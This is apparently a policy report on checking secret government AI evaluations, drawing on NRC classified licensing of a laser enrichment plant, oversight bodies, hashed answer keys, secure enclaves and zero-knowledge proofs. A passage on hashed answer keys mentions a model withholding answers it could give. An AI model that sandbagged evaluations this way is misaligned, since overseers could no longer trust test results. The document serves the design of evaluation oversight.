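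Anyone who offers classified evidence must also write an unclassified statement of it that is as accurate and complete as possible. The judges decide whether this statement can replace the original without harming a party or the public interest. They admit the classified evidence only if it is clearly relevant and excluding it would cause such harm. When they weigh evidence that a party has not seen, they must take into account that the party had no chance to reply. At the end, they remove any classified information that the record does not need.

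These rules do not guarantee opponents a closed hearing. In 2004 Duke Energy wanted to test fuel containing surplus weapons plutonium at its Catawba reactors in South Carolina, and asked for exemptions from some security requirements. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League got a closed hearing on the issue, but the NRC's commissioners ruled that the group's expert could see a protected document only if it was indispensable to the group's case. That is much harder to show than relevance, and an expert can hardly know whether a document is indispensable before reading it.

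In 2006, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC must consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on a spent fuel store at the Diablo Canyon plant. NRC staff then concluded that the effects would be insignificant, but withheld part of their reasoning. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a California group, asked for a closed hearing to challenge that reasoning. The NRC refused, and the same court upheld the refusal in 2011.

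### From a private invention to a secret

Silex Systems developed the laser process in Sydney in the 1990s and called it SILEX, for separation of isotopes by laser excitation. USEC agreed in 1996 to help develop it, and in 1999 the American and Australian governments signed an agreement on sharing the technology. In June 2001 the Department of Energy classified details of the process as Restricted Data. This is apparently the only time the department has used its power to classify information that a company produced without a government contract.

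It worked because few people knew the details and the owner wanted to cooperate. The department could not do the same with a dangerous answer that a chatbot had already given to thousands of users.

Commercial development continued after the technology was classified. USEC dropped out in 2003, and General Electric bought the rights in 2006 and set up what became GLE. GLE applied in June 2009 to build a plant at Wilmington, and the following January the NRC announced a hearing in the Federal Register notice *Application for License* (2010). In September 2012 the NRC issued a licence to enrich uranium up to 8%.

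GLE never built the Wilmington plant. Demand for enriched uranium had weakened after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and General Electric eventually left the venture. GLE kept its Wilmington test facility, where, according to the NRC, work has progressed from bench scale to an industrial-sized separator.

### The question the NRC declined to ask

In November 2010, while the Wilmington application was under review, the American Physical Society, the main association of American physicists, petitioned the NRC for a new rule. It would require every applicant for an enrichment or reprocessing plant to assess proliferation risk, the chance that the plant would help others obtain nuclear weapons. A laser plant might be small and use little electricity, so a secret copy could be hard to find. Commercial success in North Carolina could also encourage other countries to try the method, even if nobody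 stole the design.

The NRC issued the Wilmington licence before deciding on the petition, which it rejected in June 2013. It held that its existing rules on security, classified information and accounting for nuclear material dealt with the danger. Those rules make theft harder, but they do nothing about the encouragement a successful plant might give others.

A better defence of the NRC's decision is that a company knows its own machinery but not what foreign laboratories can do, which is for the intelligence agencies to find out. American law also requires the government to assess proliferation risks before it signs an agreement like the one with Australia, so officials had looked at the technology in 1999. But that was ten years before GLE applied to build a plant, and nobody had to repeat the assessment with what the company had learned since. The society's proposal would at least have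 required someone to assess the risks at the time of the decision.

### Paducah

GLE plans to extract usable uranium from the depleted uranium that a government enrichment plant left at Paducah. World Nuclear News reported that the licence allows up to 6 million units of enrichment (a measure of the work of separating isotopes) a year and up to 2,000 tonnes of natural-grade uranium. The plant can also make fuel enriched to 8%. GLE had begun preparing the site but had not made a final decision to invest. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Licenses World's First Commercial Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Kentucky* (2026), construction and operation remain subject to licence conditions and NRC inspection.

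The NRC originally planned for two kinds of hearing. Opponents could ask for a contested hearing, and a panel of judges would hold an uncontested hearing either way, where the judges could question the company and the NRC's staff. The staff gave notice under Subpart I that they could not practicably keep classified information out of the proceeding.

On 13 July 2026 the judges for the uncontested hearing asked the commissioners for an adviser on classification. They wanted to deal with the laser process "as openly and transparently as practicable", according to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Request to Commission* (2026).

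Six weeks later the commissioners cancelled the hearing. The NRC's *CLI-26-12* (2026) treats the contested case as the hearing that the Atomic Energy Act requires. The judges had closed that case in July after turning away everyone who wanted to take part, but the commissioners formally reopened it for this purpose. It therefore seems that no judge examined the classified process at a hearing before the NRC issued the licence. NRC staff reviewed the process, but they did not have to defend their conclusions to a panel of judges.

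### What opponents could contest

Two petitioners had asked for a contested hearing: Michael McVicker, who lives in Paducah, and the Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental group. The NRC staff opposed both requests. The judges decided that neither petitioner had standing, meaning a sufficient personal interest in the outcome. McVicker had not given an address and telephone number. The council based its claim on a member who lived 17 miles away and had not explained how contamination might reach him. That distance was more than three times the greatest at which the NRC had previously presumed standing in an enrichment case.

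The judges also found all the petitioners' arguments inadmissible. They concerned earthquakes, polluted groundwater, the combined effects of a second plant planned nearby, and whether the Department of Energy could legally sell GLE the depleted uranium. The Kentucky Resources Council had good support for the last argument, because government auditors had called the department's authority "doubtful" in 2022. But the judges ruled that the sale was irrelevant to any finding the NRC had to make. The council appealed on 3 August, and the appeal was still pending when the commissioners cancelled the uncontested hearing.

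None of these arguments concerned the secret technology. An opponent would have had trouble starting a challenge to it. Petitioners had 60 days to file and had to identify the specific parts of the application they disputed. Top Secret clearances took about eight months, so someone who applied for one on the first day would probably have missed the deadline. The judges can accept a late argument based on newly available information, but only from a petitioner who has standing.

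Petitioners could get access to sensitive but unclassified security information faster, but they had to ask for it within ten days, and each person had to submit fingerprints, pay $369 and show a need to know.

Losing at this stage also makes it hard to go to court. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court decided *NRC v. Texas* on 18 June 2025. The Court ruled that only a party to the licensing case can challenge the licence. Pillsbury explains that a party is either the applicant or someone the NRC has allowed to intervene. A group the NRC has turned away can still challenge that refusal.

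### How long the reviews took

| Plant | Method | Complete application | Licence | Time | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | Centrifuge | December 2003 | June 2006 | 30 months | Contested and uncontested |
| Ohio | Centrifuge | August 2004 | April 2007 | 32 months | Uncontested |
| Wilmington | Laser | June 2009 | September 2012 | 39 months | Uncontested |
| Paducah | Laser | June 2025 | November 2026 | 17 months | Petitions rejected, uncontested hearing cancelled |

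The NRC says the Paducah review took 16 months, counting from the day it accepted the application. Counted from the first environmental report, the review took 23 months. By any of these measures it was the fastest of the four, probably in part because the NRC had reviewed the same process before. For Orano's centrifuge plant, the agency is relying on its review of a similar Idaho plant it licensed in 2011, and the company has promised a detailed comparison of the two, according to World Nuclear News' *US enrichment plant begins accelerated review*.

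The New Mexico plant was the only one of the four with a contested hearing, yet its review was slightly shorter than the Ohio plant's. Opponents challenged the New Mexico plant over groundwater, the need for the plant and the cost of disposing of depleted uranium. In Ohio, the judges rejected every issue that local petitioners raised.

An earlier project in Louisiana shows that public issues can take much longer. The company applied in 1991 and gave up in 1998, after years of argument over matters such as the plant's effect on two nearby Black communities. Secrecy doesn't seem to have been the main cause of delay in any of these cases, though four or five plants are too few to be sure.

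### How far the comparison with AI goes

The NRC can withhold a licence until the evidence is complete, and a company cannot legally run an enrichment plant without one. Officials have no such power in voluntary AI testing. NRC staff also read the classified evidence themselves, whereas CAISI relies on outside nuclear experts.

A plant changes less than an AI model, but its design can still be unfinished when the NRC licenses it. The operator of the New Mexico plant promised to define the exact limits of its safety equipment after completing the final design, and GLE was still scaling up its process when it got the Paducah licence. The NRC handles this by attaching conditions to the licence and inspecting later. Its rules let an operator make limited changes without asking but require approval for larger ones.

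The length of the review is a bigger problem. A developer that released a model every twelve weeks, the interval between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, would release five more models during a review as long as the Paducah one.

NRC licensing also differs from NNSA model testing in who knows the classified information. GLE's engineers understand the laser process at least as well as anyone at the NRC, so they can answer questions in closed meetings and correct a reviewer's mistakes. Secrecy in an NRC case mainly excludes the public, but when the NNSA tests a model, secrecy may also exclude the developer, who is then in much the same position as the Kentucky group.

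The NRC checks whether a company can run a plant safely and keep its design secret. It refused the physicists' request to also consider how the technology's success might help other countries build weapons. That review would have been much closer to a test of uplift, the question that matters most for AI. A civilian agency can therefore learn a good deal from the NRC's record about handling secret documents, but very little about how to judge whether a product will help someone build a bomb.

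### What AI reviewers could copy

The rules of Subpart I would be useful even in a voluntary system, because they are designed for parties that may not see all the evidence. If the NNSA found that a model failed a test, it could be required to give the developer an unclassified statement as complete as secrecy allowed. A civilian official deciding what to do about the finding would then have to take into account that the developer could not reply to the classified part. Agencies could write both duties into their agreements with developers. The second duty would be less useful if the official had no power over the model's release, but it could still affect export controls and government purchases.

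The Department of Energy and CAISI could also write a joint classification guide for AI findings before the next test, as the department and the NRC did for SILEX. The guide might have to be secret, but reviewers would know in advance which kinds of results they could share.

CAISI could recruit a few people with Q clearances to read the NNSA's evidence and write their own assessment. Even three or four would let it question a weapons laboratory's conclusion, though they would be in demand whenever several developers released models in the same month. Like the NRC's, their public reports could cover every subject and give a conclusion even where the details are secret, so that outsiders would at least know that a model had been tested for nuclear risks.

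To save time, reviewers could use the kind of comparison that Orano promised. A developer would list the changes since the last model the government tested, and the testers would concentrate on those. This works better for centrifuges, whose designers know what each change is supposed to do. A new training run can give a model abilities that its developer did not plan, so the testers would still need to repeat a sample of the old questions. If the results differed much from the previous model's, the testers would have to run the full test.

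If Congress made the review compulsory, it could also give the public a right to a hearing, although the Paducah case suggests that such a right may not help someone who lives 17 miles away. Few people could base an objection to an AI model on where they live, so Congress would have to decide who may object.

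## Checking evaluators whose work is secret

If an NRC reviewer misjudges the safety of an enrichment plant, the company's engineers can object, and inspectors may spot the problem once the plant is running. A mistake in a secret AI test is harder to catch because the people most likely to notice it are the developer's engineers and outside researchers, and most of them are not allowed to read the report.

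### How a secret test can go wrong unnoticed

Suppose a weapons laboratory reports that a model solved 6 of 40 problems. The model might have solved 20 if the staff had set up its coding tool properly, and the developer's engineers would probably have noticed the mistake within an hour. The problems might have been written for weaker models. Two graders might have disagreed about ten of the answers, and the summary might give only the senior grader's verdict. In each case, a reader without a security clearance sees the same 6 out of 40, or no score at all.

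Commercial tests have a milder form of this problem. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly because those results depended on the company's internal testing software. But the reviewers could still read and criticize the claims, and Anthropic could choose to release more, which a weapons laboratory is often not allowed to do.

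Testers can also come under pressure. An official who has promised companies a quick review has a reason to treat a borderline result as a pass. The pressure to fail a model can be just as strong. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that people involved in the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 said personality clashes, and a government struggling to keep up with the technology, had led officials to impose a crude measure in haste. A White House official replied that "our hands were tied". Anthropic could at least dispute the evidence in public, because it came from Amazon and was not classified.

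When part of a secret result becomes public, nobody can correct the impression it makes. That same month, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing what the head of the NSA had said about a classified exercise with Anthropic's Mythos. The model reportedly found weaknesses in classified government systems within hours, though a source who spoke to the Associated Press qualified the account, according to Capacity (2026). Outsiders could not tell how well defended the systems were or how much help the model had.

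### Testers who are also customers

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to build an AI platform for science using the Department of Energy's data and supercomputers, so the department needs good models as well as safe ones. Its laboratories were already customers. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people. By that time Idaho National Laboratory was also trying it out for coding, according to FedScoop. CAISI has a similar but smaller conflict of interest. ExecutiveGov reports that it supplies test methods for USAi, a platform meant to speed up agencies' adoption of AI.

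A laboratory that relies on a model has a reason not to find a fault that would end its access to the model. It may also want to use the dangerous ability it is testing for. As of January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive hacking, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. At the time, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was responsible for testing whether models were dangerously good at hacking. Livermore has a similar conflict, because its weapon designers could use a model whose understanding of weapon physics its testers would consider a hazard.

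This conflict could bias a result in either direction. An agency might play down a danger to keep its supplier in business, or exaggerate it so that only the government gets the model. Either would be easy to do in a secret test, though there is no public evidence that an agency has done so.

The argument for the present arrangement is that people who work with a model every day know it best and find strengths and quirks that a short test misses. The Pentagon also tests each new Claude model before approving it for use, with prompts that resemble real work, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. There is hardly an alternative for nuclear matters, because any new body would have to recruit its weapons scientists from the same national laboratories.

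This is a good argument for having the laboratories do the tests, but not for letting the offices that buy AI influence the results. The Department of Energy could give the testers a separate budget and a separate chain of command. It could also publish a list of the models each laboratory uses, which would reveal nothing about weapons.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government's dispute with Anthropic began over permitted uses of Claude. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" on a new military platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude's training and testing had not shown it to be safe for either use. One disagreement was over whether the military could use Claude to help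 shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, according to a Washington Post account that Salem cites.

Judge Rita Lin's August ruling and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describe the main events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses |
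| 27 February | Trump tells every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth orders the supply-chain designation |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates the company a supply-chain risk |
| 26 March | Lin suspends the government's measures |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a parallel designation under another law |
| 27 August | Lin rules the measures unlawful |
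| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the parallel designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and raised no concern about its security. He threatened either to label Anthropic a risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating the company as essential. On 4 March, the day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

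The dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons soon reached the nuclear agencies. On 2 March the NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that used Anthropic's models and sent the company "stop-work" orders. The NRC had already refused a request to authorise a Claude model. Lin ruled that the Department of Energy and the NRC had acted unlawfully. Her order does not specify whether the NNSA also stopped its safety testing, which checked whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear bomb.

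The two courts disagreed about the risk. Lin rejected the claim of hidden access and found that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The appeals court's majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, so the ruling may not last.

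During the oral argument in May, one of the majority judges called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Careful testing is the usual answer to that worry, but Lin noted that the Pentagon's record did not cover its ability to test each model before use, or why such tests would fail to reveal hidden biases. The government had evaluators but did not visibly use them to justify the designation.

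The dispute also made any test the government might run less credible. If the NNSA had reported in March that Claude was dangerous, many people would have suspected retaliation, while a finding that Claude was safe would have seemed to contradict the president. Other developers may have learned not to publicise the limits they find in their own tests.

Some cooperation continued. By April the NSA was reportedly using Mythos, and Amodei was discussing joint projects with White House officials. In early September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", but the Pentagon insisted that the designation still stood, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). A developer could be on good terms with the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, while on bad terms with the Pentagon, which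 houses the NSA.

### Auditors, committees and cleared scientists

Several institutions can inspect secret programmes, though their record is mainly in subjects other than AI. Each large department has an inspector general, who audits it and reports to both its head and Congress. Homeland Security's inspector general reported frankly on the failings of that department's cyber warnings. Inspectors general can check whether testers followed their own procedures, kept their records and disclosed conflicts of interest, but they are less able to judge whether a physicist graded an answer correctly. They are also vulnerable to dismissal. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them, including those for Energy and Defense. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued.

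The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so the president cannot simply dismiss its auditors. Some of the auditors have security clearances, and the office often publishes unclassified versions of secret reports. It has criticised the Department of Energy's management for decades. In July 2026 it found that the department's new contracts for nuclear cleanup had not consistently made the work faster or the costs more reliable, according to Law360's *GAO Finds Flaws With DOE's Nuclear Cleanup Contract Model*. Intelligence agencies have been more reluctant to give the office access. A 2011 directive told them to cooperate but left them room to refuse, so the office would probably learn more about tests by the department's NNSA than about tests by the NSA.

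Congressional committees can hold closed hearings and cut budgets, but they depend on what agencies tell them. The law behind the designation that Lin struck down required Hegseth to explain his reasons to several committees, but Lin found that his letters did not describe any milder measures the Pentagon had considered. Committees can investigate more deeply if they have time, but developers now replace a model within months. Senate staff spent more than three years on about six million pages of CIA records before finishing a report on the agency's interrogation programme in 2012.

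JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, comes closest to what AI testing needs. It has advised the government on technical questions since 1960, and many of its members have clearances. In 2006 it reviewed secret work by Los Alamos and Livermore on how plutonium ages inside warheads. It broadly agreed with the laboratories that the plutonium in most types of warhead had a minimum lifetime of more than 100 years, and the government released a short public summary. A similar panel could review an AI test's threat model, questions and grades, then publish its opinion of the method. But JASON depends on the agencies that hire it. In 2019 the Pentagon ended the group's main contract, and the NNSA had to provide a temporary one.

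Since the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore have reviewed each other's assessments of the weapons they designed. A National Academies committee judged in 2015 that this peer review was healthy. For AI, a second laboratory could grade the same model answers without seeing the first laboratory's grades.

A second laboratory would help less if it made the same mistakes as the first. If each laboratory misses 20% of dangerous models and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 4%. If half of each laboratory's misses come from a shared blind spot, both will miss about 11%. Some shared blind spots are likely, since the laboratories have the same parent agency and already share OpenAI's models on Venado. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment could be a more independent second evaluator, if both governments agreed that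 the 1958 defence agreement covered the material.

### Hashed answer keys

Some technical methods let one party check another's work without seeing its secrets. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes one for test answers that uses hashes, which are short codes computed from the answers. A person can hash a guess and compare the codes, but can't run the calculation backwards to recover the answer.

1. Several experts each write questions and hash the correct answers. They mix the question into each hash so that attackers cannot prepare one table of hashes for every question.
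2. An auditor, who sees only the questions and hashes, sends each expert the others' questions.
3. The experts answer those they feel sure about, hash their answers and return them.
4. The auditor discards questions that too few experts answered or on which the hashes disagree.
5. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes. A developer can then hash its model's answers and count the matches.

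The auditor can thus check that experts agree without learning what they agree on. The method proves that a model's answer matches theirs exactly, and it requires very few resources. But changing even one character changes the hash, so the method only works for questions with short, standard answers, such as the name of a chemical, and cannot score an explanation or a design.

Short answers are also easy to guess. An attacker facing a yes-or-no question has to hash only two words. To slow guessing, Bricman proposes a deliberately slow calculation that takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. Trying a list of 10,000 possible answers would then take about a week on one core, but only ten minutes on a thousand. A language model could shorten the search further by putting the likeliest answers first. Bricman concedes that the method cannot detect a model that withholds answers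 it could give.

The method has a worse flaw for nuclear secrets. The questions are public, and a match confirms a correct guess, just as a grade would. Testers could instead add a long secret random number to each answer before hashing it. This would make guessing hopeless, but it would also prevent public scoring. The laboratory could still publish the hashes before a test and later give the numbers to a cleared inspector, who could confirm that nobody had changed the answer key after seeing the results.

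### Secure enclaves

An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer chip that keeps its data encrypted, so that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read it. The chip also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running inside. A developer can put its model in the enclave and a tester can add the questions without either having to show its secret to the other. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that developers may need to keep model weights even from some of their own staff, so handing the weights to a government laboratory is a lot to ask.

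The non-profit OpenMined tried this in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the steps. Each side put its secret on its own server, along with a fake version in the same format. A researcher wrote the test program using the fakes. Both sides read the program, checked the enclave's attestation and gave their approval. Their servers then sent the real material, encrypted, to the enclave, which ran the test. Only the researcher received the result. The enclave then shut down and erased what was left.

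OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a pilot that took 28 minutes. Moving the material and running the test took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The chips lose less than 5% of their speed. The paper acknowledges that the pilot did not protect any real confidential material. It used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for secrets.

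In a second pilot, announced in August 2026, the research organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the testers could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions or the replies. They expect the method to be especially useful for hacking tests and for government bodies. The pilot did not show that an enclave could handle the largest new models, because Flash-Lite is a small model that Google had released the year before. NIST is also working with OpenMined on tests that protect both sides.

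An enclave can prove that the agreed program ran on the material both sides supplied, but not that the questions were any good. Both sides also have to trust the chip's maker and whoever checks the attestation. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves by disturbing the hardware or by measuring signals such as timing, and Trask and colleagues warn that linking many chips to run a large model creates new ways to leak information. A weapons laboratory with the machine in its own building would have the physical access and skills to attempt such attacks, so the developer would still have to trust the laboratory somewhat.

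Enclaves also work better for fixed lists of questions than for conversation. A weapons scientist who wants to follow up on an odd answer needs a program that allows free questioning, and the developer has to approve that program without knowing what the scientist will ask.

### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) applies the idea to test scores. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, runs the test, and produces a proof that a model with that hash gave those results. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. When the product later replies to a customer, the developer can attach a proof containing the same hash, which shows the customer that the product is the model that was tested. This would solve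 the problem of testing the wrong version.

Zero-knowledge proofs can keep the testers' material hidden too. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that these proofs can certify training, testing or a single reply without revealing sensitive data or the model. Unlike enclaves, they do not require anyone to trust a chip.

Producing these proofs takes an enormous amount of computing. The 2024 scheme worked with small models. Another system from that year, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). At that rate, 500 questions would take about five days. Frontier models are much larger and may write many pages of reasoning for each answer. A proof also covers only calculations, so it can establish what the model wrote but not whether a weapons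 scientist was right to call it dangerous.

### The parallel with warheads

Arms inspectors face a similar problem. A country dismantling a nuclear warhead wants to prove that the warhead is real without letting foreign inspectors see its design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead and displays only a pass or a fail. The host fears that the device records secrets, and the inspector fears that it passes fakes. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such barriers make inspection equipment more complex and harder to certify. Anyone shown only a pass or fail from a classified AI test has to trust the test in the same way.

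*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) proposes comparing the warhead under inspection with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The inspector sends neutrons through each one onto an array of detectors that count them. Beforehand, the host secretly loads the detectors with a "negative" of the expected picture. If 3,000 neutrons should reach a certain spot, for example, the host loads 2,000 counts there, so that a genuine warhead brings the total to 5,000. The host does the same at every other spot, so a genuine warhead produces a uniform picture that reveals nothing about its design, while a fake leaves visible differences.

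The host could still cheat by preparing a special negative to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector chooses at random which loaded array goes with which object. The host has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, and over five rounds the chance is

1 − (1/2)^5 ≈ 97%

Glaser (2015) puts the confidence level at 95%. A 2015 article by the American Physical Society reported little progress after the 2014 paper, and little need for it. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated the comparison with real detectors. The method's main weakness is that both sides must first agree on a genuine reference warhead.

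AI testers have no equivalent of the reference warhead, because nobody can produce a model that everyone agrees is safe. But they could borrow the inspector's random choice. A laboratory would write two sets of questions for each test, add a secret random number to each set, and publish the hashes. An outsider would then toss a coin to decide which set the laboratory used on the model and which it gave to a cleared panel to examine. If the laboratory had deliberately made one set too easy or too hard, the panel would have an even chance of getting that set. A laboratory that tried this in five tests would have only about a 3% chance of keeping every bad set from the panel. The panel would still need members who could recognise a bad question about weapon design, and most people with that expertise work for the laboratories.
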